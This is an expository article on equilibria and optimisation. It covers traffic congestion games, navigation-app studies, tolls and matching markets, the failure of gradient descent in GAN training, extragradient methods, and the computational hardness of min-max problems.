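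This is a *congestion game*, in which players choose among shared resources and the value of using each one depends only on how many players use it. The economist Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that such games always have an equilibrium in which no player chooses at random. The proof uses a function called the *potential*. When one driver changes roads and the others stay put, the potential changes by exactly as much as that driver's travel time. If drivers switch one at a time, and only when doing so shortens their trip, the potential falls with every switch. There are finitely many ways to divide the drivers between the roads, so the switching must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

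If $s$ is the share of drivers on the short road, the potential $\Phi$ and the average travel time $A$, both per driver, are very nearly

$$\Phi(s) = 60(1-s) + 30s^2, \qquad A(s) = 60(1-s) + 60s^2.$$

$\Phi$ is lowest at $s = 1$, where everyone takes the short road, and $A$ is lowest at $s = 1/2$. The minima differ because $A$ includes the delay that each driver causes to the others and $\Phi$ does not.

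As with the two hospitals that withheld their records, the equilibrium minimises a function, but not the one people care about. That function, the potential, is bowl-shaped when no road gets faster as traffic grows and each driver is a tiny part of the traffic. Ordinary optimisation can then find the equilibrium for a whole city's road network. Traffic is therefore one of the tractable kinds of game that Wadia and colleagues hope to find, and it does not support the idea that equilibria are always harder to compute than optima.

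The *price of anarchy* is the average travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest average possible. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it cannot exceed 4/3 on any network where each road's travel time rises in a straight line with its traffic. Real roads tend to stay fast until they are nearly full and then slow down sharply, which can make the ratio much larger. If the short road took 60 minutes times the tenth power of the share of drivers using it, everyone would still choose it and the trip would still take 60 minutes. The best split would average about 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy would be about 3.5.

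Competition for something scarce is not always wasteful. Jordan describes experiments in which a mouse learns that the left branch of a maze has twice as much food as the right. A mouse on its own would do best by always going left, yet real mice go left only about two thirds of the time. This makes sense when many mice share the food. If a share $p$ of them go left, each mouse there gets an amount proportional to $2/p$, while each mouse on the right gets an amount proportional to $1/(1-p)$. These amounts are equal when $p$ is 2/3, so no mouse can do better by changing branches, and no food goes to waste. Evolution may have led mice to this equilibrium, an explanation Jordan finds appealing.

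Adding a road can make everyone's journey longer, a result known as *Braess's paradox* after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed it in 1968. In a simple example, drivers have two routes to work, each with a wide stretch that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it. The northern route begins with its narrow stretch and the southern route ends with its own. Drivers divide evenly, and everyone needs 30 + 60 = 90 minutes. The city then builds a link, which takes no time to drive, from the end of the northern narrow stretch to the start of the southern one. A narrow stretch never takes longer than a wide one, so every driver now uses both narrow stretches. With everyone on them, each takes 60 minutes, and the journey takes 120. Nobody can save time by going back to a wide stretch, which also takes 60 minutes, but closing the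 link would save every driver half an hour. An app that tells drivers about a shortcut they didn't know can have the same effect as building one.

### What navigation apps do to traffic

The evidence on real cities is mixed. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) concludes that navigation apps spread congestion through the road network during the 2010s. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that this holds only up to a point.

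The researchers simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS records of private cars to estimate how many people travel between each pair of neighbourhoods. Some drivers followed routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox or TomTom. The rest took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations because people don't know the network perfectly. They raised the proportion of app users from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and ran each simulation ten times.

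As more drivers followed an app, the number of road segments in use rose slightly at first, then began to fall once a quarter to a half of drivers were following one, depending on the city and the app. In Florence, drivers used 12–14% fewer segments when everyone followed an app than when nobody did. The drop was 10–14% in Rome and 4–7% in Milan. Traffic moved onto highways and main roads, which make up only about 6% of the network. In Florence, their share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36%.

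Emissions sometimes fell even though drivers used fewer roads. In heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19–22% when everyone used them. In Rome, most apps cut emissions when a minority of drivers used them, but as use grew, four of the six services eventually raised emissions above the level without any app, by between 0.5% (one TomTom setting) and 9% (Bing Maps). The simulation probably makes the apps look worse than they are, because Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates and so got advice based on typical traffic. A real app can detect a jam as it forms and send later drivers elsewhere.

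The best field evidence comes from a six-month Google Maps experiment in ten large American cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). In each city, the researchers chose about 100 often-congested road segments and changed the algorithm so that it added an extra penalty to them when choosing routes. This steered drivers onto alternatives with similar travel times. Fewer than 2% of trips got a different recommendation.

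Google switched the whole city between the two algorithms on alternate days, because rerouting only some drivers and comparing them with others in the same city would have underestimated the benefit. Moving one driver off a crowded highway also speeds up the drivers who stay, so the comparison group would have shared the benefit. The Wisconsin study did not have this problem, as long as one student's risk label had little effect on another's graduation.

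On the chosen segments, traffic moved about 2% faster on days with the new algorithm and used 0.5–1% less fuel. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. Everyone on those roads benefited, including people who don't use Google Maps. A 0.35% higher speed saves a driver only about six seconds on a half-hour trip, but Arora and Kreidieh estimate that across a city the improvement could save thousands of tons of carbon dioxide a year.

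Their results are for roads rather than individual drivers, and some of the drivers whom Google rerouted may have lost a little time. In Atlanta the algorithm moved traffic from the central highway to roads around the edge of the city. Those roads stayed fast, but the people who live beside them got more cars. Switching every day also can't show whether a faster highway would eventually attract more drivers, because people take longer than a day to change their commuting habits.

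Some towns have tried to keep through traffic out. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019) describes neighbourhoods that got speed bumps to slow their streets so that apps would send fewer drivers through them. Leonia, New Jersey, closed many streets to through traffic during commuting hours and heavily fined drivers from elsewhere. Neighbouring towns did the same, and local shops lost customers who could no longer get through.

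Advice can also go wrong because everyone gets the same message at once. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents repeatedly chose between two roads, and a trip took 100 minutes if they all chose the same one. When every agent got the same advisory, which pointed to the less crowded road but contained a warning, they avoided that road and crowded onto the other. Their trips averaged 91–96 minutes, compared with 67–74 minutes when they got numerical traffic reports instead.

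In the first round after the reports replaced the advisory, between 96% and 100% of the agents moved to the road that had been almost empty, and trips again took 94–100 minutes. Rosenthal's argument doesn't apply here because it requires drivers to switch one at a time, and these agents switched together. The swings then became smaller, but the busier road still carried about 70–75% of the agents on average. People who got the warning took the less crowded road, so a message tested on human drivers may not work for software that chooses routes for them.

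### Who takes the slow road?

One response is to have a central system assign the routes. In the example with 1,000 drivers, it would send 500 each way and cut the average trip from 60 minutes to 45. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that routes close to the best overall assignment reduced the time lost in congestion by up to 30%, saving each driver one to three minutes. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) reports a simulation of New York City in which coordinated routes eased the worst congestion that arose when every car took its own shortest path.

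Wadia and colleagues object that such a system often has no good basis for deciding who goes where. They make the point about restaurants, where sending one group to one place and another elsewhere would be arbitrary, unfair and economically inefficient. On the roads, the system has no information about which drivers are about to miss a flight. Cornacchia and colleagues add that apps can neither force drivers to comply nor predict whether they will, and conclude that the best overall assignment cannot be achieved.

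A planner could reply that drivers can take turns. If each of the 1,000 drivers took the long road every other day, they would all average 45 minutes and nobody would ever be slower than at the equilibrium. A system can also get some of the benefit by making only small requests of drivers. Çolak, Lima and González found in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* that central routing saves significant time even if it gives only moderate weight to the common good. Google's experiment needed no enforcement because the detours were small.

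Google didn't ask the drivers, though, as Smith (2026) complained in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, on the conservative news site RedState. The complaint is reasonable, because people who ask an app for the fastest route expect to get it. But if changing 2% of trips is enough, an app might find that many volunteers by telling drivers what the detour is for, which would address the lack of consent.

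Unlike a toll, taking turns still doesn't account for how urgent each driver's trip is. Say 500 of the drivers are in a hurry and value a minute at $1, while the other 500 value it at 20 cents. The table shows the total value of the time all the drivers spend on the road.

| | Average trip | Total cost of time |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone on the short road** | 60 minutes | $36,000 |
| **Even split by lottery** | 45 minutes | $27,000 |
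| **Even split, hurried drivers on the short road** | 45 minutes | $21,000 |

A toll of $10 on the short road produces the last of these splits without anyone finding out who is in a hurry. With an even split, the short road saves 30 minutes, which is worth $30 to a hurried driver and $6 to the others, so only the hurried drivers pay. The city could then give the $5,000 it collects to the drivers on the long road, $10 each. The difference in price between the roads would be $20, still between $6 and $30, so nobody would switch. Compared with the original equilibrium, the hurried drivers would be $20 better off and the others $10. Wadia and colleagues suggest that such systems aim to make each person better off for taking part.

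The weakness of a toll is that willingness to pay depends on income as well as need. A cleaner who is late for a shift may turn down a $10 toll that an executive pays without thinking, and $10 in compensation may not make up for the trouble at work. Paying people to use the long road could also attract drivers who would otherwise stay at home. Tolls are still the most established of these remedies. Singapore has charged drivers to enter its centre since 1975, and London since 2003.

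### Markets in which both sides choose

Jordan prefers a third response, in which the owners of the scarce thing also have a say. Wadia and colleagues sketch how this might work for restaurants. Someone looking for dinner agrees to briefly share their location, price range, favourite cuisine and similar facts with nearby restaurants. The restaurants reply with offers, perhaps 10% off for arriving within 15 minutes, and the customer picks one. A half-empty restaurant has a reason to make a better offer than a full one, so customers spread out without a central system assigning them.

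This market is hypothetical, and it wouldn't work the same way for roads, because without a toll there is no way to turn drivers away or offer them a discount. The paper's real example is United Masters, which has signed more than 1.5 million musicians. When a brand needs a song, a model suggests one and the company pays the artist immediately. Other brands can see how audiences react and approach the artist themselves. This shows that a platform can combine recommendations with payments, but it's weak evidence about congestion, because a song, like a film, can reach any number of people at once.

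Matching markets deal with scarcity more directly. Every year, an algorithm assigns new doctors in the United States to hospitals, using a ranked list from each doctor and each hospital. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the basic method in 1962. In the version where doctors apply, with one place per hospital, it works like this:

1. Each doctor without a place applies to the highest hospital on their list that has not yet rejected them.
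2. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest, including any it was already keeping, and rejects the rest.
3. The steps repeat until every doctor has a place or has run out of hospitals.

The result is *stable*, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than the partners they got. If a doctor prefers another hospital, that hospital has already rejected them for someone it ranks higher. The even split of drivers isn't stable, because nothing stops a driver on the long road from switching. Basing assignments on rankings also addresses the objection that they are arbitrary, although rankings don't show how strongly anyone wants a place.

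A market can have several stable matchings. Suppose Ana prefers City Hospital and Ben prefers Lake Hospital, but City prefers Ben and Lake prefers Ana. Giving both doctors their first choice is stable, and so is giving both hospitals theirs. When the doctors apply, the algorithm finds the stable matching that is best for the doctors.

### When people must learn what they want

Gale and Shapley's method assumes that people know their preferences. Lydia Liu, Horia Mania and Jordan dropped this assumption for one side of the market in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (2020). In their model, $N$ agents choose repeatedly among $K$ options. Each agent has to learn how good the options are for it by trying them, as in the bandit problem at the Greek border, but here the options also rank the agents. Jordan explains in *An Alternative View on AI* that when several agents choose the same option,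 only the one it ranks highest gets a reward.

In the main version of the model, a platform coordinates the agents. In each round, every agent scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, much like Eva's, and ranks the options by score. The platform applies Gale and Shapley's algorithm to these rankings and to the options' rankings of the agents, which it already knows. Each agent then tries its assigned option and updates that option's score.

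An invented example shows how one agent's exploration can hurt another. Ana and Ben are freelance translators, and two clients, X and Y, both prefer Ana. On average, a job for X is worth 10.1 to Ana and a job for Y is worth 10. For Ben, the values are 2 and 8. The only stable matching pairs Ana with X and Ben with Y. But the value of a job varies, with a standard deviation of 1, so Ana needs about 800 jobs from each client before the difference of 0.1 is twice the typical error in her comparison. Each time she tries Y, she loses 0.1 on average, but Ben has to work for X and loses 6. After 800 such jobs, Ana's total loss, or regret, is 80 and Ben's is 4,800, even though Ben may have known early on that he preferred Y.

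If the gap in Ana's rewards were 0.05, she would need four times as many jobs. Each would cost her half as much, so her regret would only double, but Ben's would quadruple. For a single learner, mistakes between similar options are frequent but cheap. In a market, they can be expensive for somebody else. This explains the square in the main result, which bounds each agent's regret after $T$ rounds by

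$$\text{Regret}_i(T) \;\le\; C\,\frac{N K \log T}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant that depends on the size of the rewards, and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between two options' average rewards for any agent, not just agent $i$. Since $\log T$ grows much more slowly than $T$, the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Jordan adds that no single agent has an incentive to deviate from the method. That doesn't help Ben, who would pay Ana to stop experimenting but has no way to pay her in this model.

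The bound compares each agent's rewards with those from its worst partner in any stable matching, and it requires a central platform. Later papers removed both limitations. In *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (2021), Liu, Feng Ruan, Mania and Jordan let agents choose for themselves after seeing who got which option in the previous round, with regret that grows with the square of $\log T$. Fang Kong and Shuai Li, in *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (2023), had agents explore first and then run Gale and Shapley's method among themselves. They bounded regret against each agent's best stable partner by a multiple of $K \log T/\Delta^2$. Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues added payments between the two sides in *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* (2021). They measured how far a market was from equilibrium by the smallest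 subsidy that would keep everyone from leaving for a better deal.

All of these are theorems about simplified markets. Hospitals have used matching algorithms for decades, but both sides state their preferences in advance. The learning versions assume that people can try the same options many times and that their preferences don't change as they do. This might suit a platform for short freelance jobs, but not doctors, who usually do one residency and can't try several hospitals first.

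## Generative adversarial networks: why gradient descent fails to find equilibria

Drivers and translators compete because roads and clients are scarce. In a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, engineers create the competition by training two neural networks against each other to teach one of them to produce realistic images. The engineers choose the data, both players and the rules. If equilibria are harder to find than minima, the difficulty should appear here even without human behaviour to complicate it.

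Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. One network, the *generator* $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The other, the *discriminator* $D$, receives either a real photograph $x$ or one of the generator's images, and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks have the same objective, but they pull it in opposite directions:

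$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real photographs a high probability, and the second is high when it gives fakes a low one. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise the sum and the generator's parameters to lower it. The generator never receives a real photograph. It improves only through the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how to change a fake to make it look more real.

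The equilibrium of this game is what the engineers are after. If a certain kind of image is three times as common among the photographs as among the fakes, the discriminator's best answer for it is 3/4. In general, if $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ measure how common image $x$ is among photographs and fakes, the best answer is

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

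When fakes match photographs exactly, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image and the objective equals $-\log 4$, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that any mismatch gives a higher value against the best discriminator, so only a perfect generator is optimal. They also prove that training produces a perfect generator if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every round and training can adjust the generator's distribution, $p_g$, directly in small steps. The proof does not cover real training, which adjusts a network's parameters instead, usually with one or a few discriminator steps for each generator step.

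### What goes wrong in training

Early in training, the discriminator can easily recognise the fakes. If it gives a fake a 0.01 probability of being real, $\log(1-D)$ changes at a rate of only about 1 as that probability rises, while $\log D$ changes at a rate of 100. Minimising $\log(1-D)$ therefore gives the generator a weak signal when it has most to learn, so Goodfellow and colleagues recommended training it to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. With this change, the players' payoffs no longer add up to zero, which means that most engineers never trained the original min-max game. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the min-max version is mostly of interest because it is easy to analyse.

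Another failure is *mode collapse*, where the generator produces only a few kinds of image. Suppose the training data are handwritten digits and the current discriminator is worst at spotting fake sevens. The generator's best response is to produce only the most convincing seven. The discriminator then learns to reject sevens, the generator switches to ones, and the cycle continues. A generator that fully minimised its loss against a fixed discriminator would therefore be useless, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training it too much between updates of the discriminator. Five years later, *Spectral Regularization for Combating Mode Collapse in GANs* (2019) still described this kind of instability as one of the major obstacles to applications.

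The best-documented failures come from BigGAN, a family of image generators that Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) describe in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. The researchers made the networks larger and used more images in each training step. The quality score in the table is the inception score, a rough measure on which real photographs score 233.

| Images per step | Parameters | Training collapsed after | Quality score |
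|---|---|---|---|
| **256** | 82 million | no collapse in 1,000,000 steps | 52.5 |
| **1,024** | 82 million | no collapse in 1,000,000 steps | 63.0 |
| **2,048** | 82 million | 732,000 steps | 76.9 |
| **2,048** | 174 million | about 295,000 steps | 93.0 |
| **2,048, improved design** | 158 million | about 165,000 steps | 99.3 |

Quality rose with scale, but training collapsed sooner. Brock and colleagues therefore stopped training early and used a copy of the network saved just before the collapse. Penalising the discriminator for reacting too sharply to small changes in an image prevented collapse, but it cut the quality score by 45% at the usual strength and by 20% at the lowest strength that worked.

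Brock and colleagues looked for the cause of BigGAN's training collapse in each network separately. Some of the generator's weights grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse, but limiting them did not prevent it. The discriminator classified over 98% of its training photographs correctly but only 50–55% of new ones, so it had memorised the training photographs. The researchers concluded that the instability came from the interaction between the two networks. BigGAN still achieved an Inception Score of 166.5 on images of 128 by 128 pixels, compared with the previous record of 52.5. Its designers achieved this by stopping training before the collapse, without waiting for the networks to reach an equilibrium.

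### The smallest game that fails

A game with two numbers can reproduce part of the problem. Suppose images differ only in brightness. Let $x$ be how much brighter the fakes are than the photographs on average, and let $y$ be how heavily the discriminator counts brightness as a sign of a fake. The discriminator's success is then $f(x, y) = xy$, which the discriminator is trained to raise and the generator is trained to lower. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) derives this game from a widely used type of GAN by making both networks linear.

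The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where the fakes have the right brightness and the discriminator ignores brightness. If $y$ were positive, the generator could lower $f$ by making the fakes darker. If $x$ were positive, the discriminator could raise $f$ by increasing $y$.

The slope of $xy$ is $y$ with respect to $x$ and $x$ with respect to $y$. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

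$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x.$$

Starting from $(1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the players move to $(1, 0.1)$, then $(0.99, 0.2)$, then $(0.97, 0.299)$. The fakes are too bright, so the discriminator gives brightness more weight, and the generator darkens them. By the time the brightness is right, $y$ is large, so the generator goes on darkening and overshoots. To see what happens to the distance from the equilibrium, square both equations and add them:

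$$x'^2 + y'^2 = x^2 - 2\eta xy + \eta^2 y^2 + y^2 + 2\eta xy + \eta^2 x^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

The terms with $xy$ cancel, so each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01 and the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$. The players spiral outwards, and after 100 steps they are $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ times as far from the equilibrium as at the start. Smaller steps only delay this. With $\eta = 0.01$, about the same growth takes 10,000 steps.

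Alternating the steps helps a little. If the discriminator responds to the generator's new position instead of its old one, the players circle the equilibrium forever, without reaching it or spiralling away. Gidel and colleagues show that the average of their positions then approaches the equilibrium, whereas with simultaneous steps even the average moves away. Averaging over play also matters in programs for poker.

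*Extragradient*, a method that Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, does better by looking one step ahead. It computes where an ordinary step would lead, measures the slopes there, and then takes the real step from the original position using those slopes. The trial step leads to

$$\tilde{x} = x - \eta y, \qquad \tilde{y} = y + \eta x,$$

and the real step is

$$x' = x - \eta\tilde{y} = (1-\eta^2)x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta\tilde{x} = (1-\eta^2)y + \eta x.$$

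When we square and add these, the terms with $xy$ cancel again, leaving

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = \left[(1-\eta^2)^2 + \eta^2\right](x^2+y^2) = (1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4)(x^2 + y^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ the factor is 0.9901, and after 100 steps the distance has shrunk to $0.9901^{50} \approx 0.61$ of its original value. From $(1, 0)$, for example, an ordinary step leads to $(1, 0.1)$. The discriminator already penalises brightness there, so extragradient, which applies the gradient from that point to the starting point, darkens the fakes at once and moves to $(0.99, 0.1)$. The generator's update therefore accounts for the discriminator's next move, which an ordinary gradient step leaves out.

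### One problem that covers minima and equilibria

Wadia and colleagues place minimisation and games in a single framework, the *variational inequality*. Let $z$ stand for all the choices in a problem, $\mathcal{Z}$ for the set of allowed choices, and $F$ for a vector field, a rule that attaches a direction and a strength to every point. The problem is to find a point $z^*$ in $\mathcal{Z}$ such that

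$$\langle F(z^*),\, z - z^* \rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } \mathcal{Z}.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching components. It is negative when the vectors point in broadly opposite directions.

To minimise a function $f$, let $F$ be its gradient. The inequality then means that $f$ does not slope downhill from $z^*$ in any allowed direction. For example, if $z$ must lie between 0 and 1, $(z+1)^2$ is lowest at $z^* = 0$. The slope there is 2, not zero, but the only allowed moves are to the right, where the function rises. The inequality becomes $2(z - 0) \ge 0$, which holds for every allowed $z$.

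For a game, let $F$ list the gradient of each player's cost with respect to that player's own choice. In the brightness game, the generator's cost is $xy$ and the discriminator's is $-xy$, so $F(x, y) = (y, -x)$. If we compare $z^*$ with a point where only one player has changed its choice, the other players' terms are zero, so the inequality implies that this player has no downhill direction. If each player's cost is convex in its own choice, this means every player is playing a best response, so the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria. The costs in a GAN aren't convex in the networks' parameters, so a solution guarantees only that neither network can lower its cost to first order by changing its parameters slightly.

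The two uses of the framework differ in their fields. A gradient field is the slope of a height function, and someone who always walks downhill can never return to an earlier point. The field of a game may have no such function. Suppose both players in the brightness game can choose only 1 or −1, and start at $x = y = 1$, where $f = 1$. The generator gains by switching to −1, which makes $f = -1$. The discriminator then gains by switching to −1, which brings $f$ back to 1. The generator gains by returning to 1, and then the discriminator does too. After four switches, each of which benefited the player who made it, both are back where they started. No function can fall with every switch, because it would have to end at a lower value than it started with at the same point.

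In road traffic, by contrast, drivers who switch one at a time can't cycle, because Rosenthal's potential falls whenever a driver switches to a faster road. Calculus also shows that the field $(y, -x)$ has no potential. If it were the gradient of a function $h$, differentiating $h$ by $x$ and then $y$ would give 1, and doing it in the other order would give −1, but for smooth functions the order makes no difference.

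### Monotone fields and the methods that work on them

Minimisation is easiest for convex functions, and the corresponding property of a field is that it is *monotone*:

$$\langle F(z) - F(w),\, z - w \rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } w.$$

With one variable, this means that $F$ never decreases, like the slope of any bowl-shaped function. More generally, the gradient of a convex function is monotone, and so is the field of a zero-sum game whose objective is convex for the minimiser and concave for the maximiser.

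If $F(z^*) = 0$, monotonicity implies that the direction of an ordinary step, $-F(z)$, is never more than 90 degrees away from the direction of the solution. But the angle can be exactly 90 degrees, which allows players to circle the solution without approaching it. In the brightness game, $\langle F(z), z\rangle = yx - xy = 0$ at every point, so every step is perpendicular to the direction of the solution.

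Wadia and colleagues show why this defeats the naive method, which repeats $z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta F(z_k)$. Without constraints, the new squared distance from the solution is

$$\|z_{k+1} - z^*\|^2 = \|z_k - z^*\|^2 - 2\eta\,\langle F(z_k),\, z_k - z^*\rangle + \eta^2\|F(z_k)\|^2.$$

The middle term is progress towards the solution and the last term is overshoot. For the gradient of a smooth convex function, the inner product in the middle term is at least a fixed fraction of $\|F(z_k)\|^2$, a property called *co-coercivity*. Progress therefore outweighs overshoot if the steps are small enough, and gradient descent approaches a minimum. In the brightness game, progress is zero and only the overshoot remains, so gradient descent moves away from the equilibrium however small the steps are.

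The naive method does work when the game's field is *strongly monotone*, meaning that the inner product in the definition is at least $\mu\|z-w\|^2$ for some positive $\mu$. The field must also be *Lipschitz*, which means that it changes between any two points by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Each step then multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by at most $1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2L^2$, which is below 1 when the step size $\eta$ is below $2\mu/L^2$.

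Engineers can create strong monotonicity by adding penalties. With a small penalty on large values for both players, the objective becomes $xy + 0.05x^2 - 0.05y^2$ and $\mu = 0.1$. The naive method with a step size of 0.1 then multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 0.9901 at each step, and its moves are identical to those of extragradient on the original game. A penalty usually shifts the equilibrium, but this one doesn't because the equilibrium was already at zero.

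The *proximal point method* needs no penalty. It repeats $z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta F(z_{k+1})$, using the field at the point where the step will end. Read backwards, each step is a naive step with the direction of the field reversed, and on a monotone field such steps never bring points closer together. Going forwards therefore never moves them apart, and Wadia and colleagues prove that

$$\|z_{k+1} - z^*\|^2 \le \|z_k - z^*\|^2 - \eta^2\|F(z_{k+1})\|^2.$$

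The distance shrinks until the field is zero, whatever the step size. But $z_{k+1}$ appears on both sides of the equation, so each step requires solving another problem, which is rarely practical for a large network. Extragradient approximates the end point with a trial step. The table gives the conditions for each method, assuming an equilibrium exists.

| | Next point | Converges if | Distance after 100 steps of 0.1 on $xy$ |
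|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive method** | $z - \eta F(z)$ | $F$ is strongly monotone and Lipschitz, with $\eta < 2\mu/L^2$ | 1.64 |
| **Proximal point** | $z - \eta F(\text{next point})$ | $F$ is monotone | 0.61 |
| **Extragradient** | $z - \eta F(z - \eta F(z))$ | $F$ is monotone and Lipschitz, with $\eta < 1/L$ | 0.61 |

Extragradient computes two gradients per step, so each step takes twice as much computation. Gidel and colleagues also studied a variant that reuses the trial gradient from the previous step and computes only one new gradient.

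### Do real GANs circle?

The field of a GAN made of neural networks is generally not monotone, so none of these guarantees applies. An equilibrium may not even exist (*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, 2020). Gidel and colleagues still tried combining extragradient with Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent. They trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and measured image quality by the inception score. With averaged parameters, the extragradient version scored 8.47, compared with 8.01 for the better of the two standard versions. This 6% improvement suggests that circling is part of the problem in practice, but probably not all of it.

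Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*. They measured the direction of the field on artificial data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and found substantial rotation around the points where training settled.

Berard and colleagues also found that many of those points were stable but weren't Nash equilibria, even locally. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that training a GAN means finding an equilibrium. With the discriminator frozen, the generator could have lowered its loss by moving in some direction. In actual training, the discriminator would respond, and the same move would raise the generator's loss. They compare this to a ball on a saddle, which rolls off if the saddle is still but can stay in the middle if the saddle rotates fast enough. The GANs still produced excellent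 images. They were small even for 2019, but the result suggests that a useful generator doesn't require a Nash equilibrium.

### Why no method is fast on every game

Extragradient and related methods can find equilibria in monotone games. Whether a better method could do so in all smooth two-player games is a question about the complexity class PPAD, which is defined by a problem called End of a Line.

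Imagine a building with $2^n$ rooms connected by one-way corridors. Each room has at most one corridor leading in and one leading out. You start in a room with an exit but no entrance, and have to find another room that has only an entrance or only an exit. There must be one, because if you follow the corridors you can never return to a room you have visited. The first room has no entrance, and you have already used the only entrance to each of the others. Since the building is finite, the walk must end, but it can be extremely long. With $n = 100$, visiting every room at a billion rooms per second would take about 40 trillion years. You have two short programs that compute the next and previous rooms from any room's number, but nobody knows how to use them to find a shortcut in general.

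PPAD contains every problem that an efficient procedure can translate into this puzzle. Computing a Nash equilibrium is one of the hardest problems in the class. As with the puzzle, the proof that a solution exists doesn't provide a quick way to find it.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) explain in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* why minimisation avoids such long walks. If a function lies between 0 and 1 and every step lowers it by at least 0.001, the walk must end within 1,000 steps. You can also use the function's value to judge how far along the path you are. When one player lowers the function and the other raises it, the same few values can recur indefinitely, so you can't use them to work out your position. The path may be as long as the one through the building, or it may be a loop.

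Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a point where neither player can gain much by a short move is PPAD-hard. Their games had joint constraints, which limit one player's choices according to the other's, such as a rule that $x$ and $y$ must stay within 0.1 of each other. GANs have no such constraints, since any generator can face any discriminator. The joint constraints were essential to the proof, because it also applied to objectives that are concave for the maximiser, and efficient methods exist for those objectives when the players choose independently.

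In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni removed this condition in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proving that finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when the players choose independently. Proofs that equilibria are hard to compute usually make one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game, if one player gains by being close, the other gains by moving away. They instead built games from two hard problems. At any local equilibrium, either the players' positions encode an answer to one problem, or the encoding fails in a way that reveals an answer to the other.

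That theorem assumes that no efficient method exists for PPAD. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, published by Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues in May 2026, proves a limit that doesn't depend on this assumption. In the worst case, the number of times an algorithm has to evaluate the objective or its gradient grows exponentially with the number of variables or the required accuracy. This holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing time between evaluations. For minimisation, a number of evaluations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ is enough to get within $\epsilon$ of a stationary point, a point with no downhill direction.

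The hard games so far had complicated objectives, so simpler ones might still have been easy. In June 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when the objective is a quadratic polynomial and each variable appears in at most three terms. The brightness game is also quadratic, but it is easy because each player controls one number and the objective is linear in that number. The hard cases include terms such as $x_1x_2$, where one player controls both variables. These terms curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so the objective is neither convex nor concave in that player's choice.

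Equilibria can be hard to find even when each player controls a single number, if the objective is more complicated. In October 2026, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues proved in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that, in the worst case, any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ evaluations to reach an error of $\epsilon$. Making the error a hundred times smaller therefore raises this minimum about tenfold. A single player choosing one number would need only about seven more evaluations for the same improvement, because each one can halve the interval that contains a stationary point.

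### What worst-case hardness means for training

Bernasconi and Castiglioni's worst-case theorem establishes that every method is slow on some games. They present this as a more fundamental reason for the trouble people have had with GANs, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The games in the proof encode logical circuits, and nobody has shown that GANs trained on photographs contain anything similar. Finding the lowest point of an arbitrary smooth function is also intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent routinely trains very large networks.

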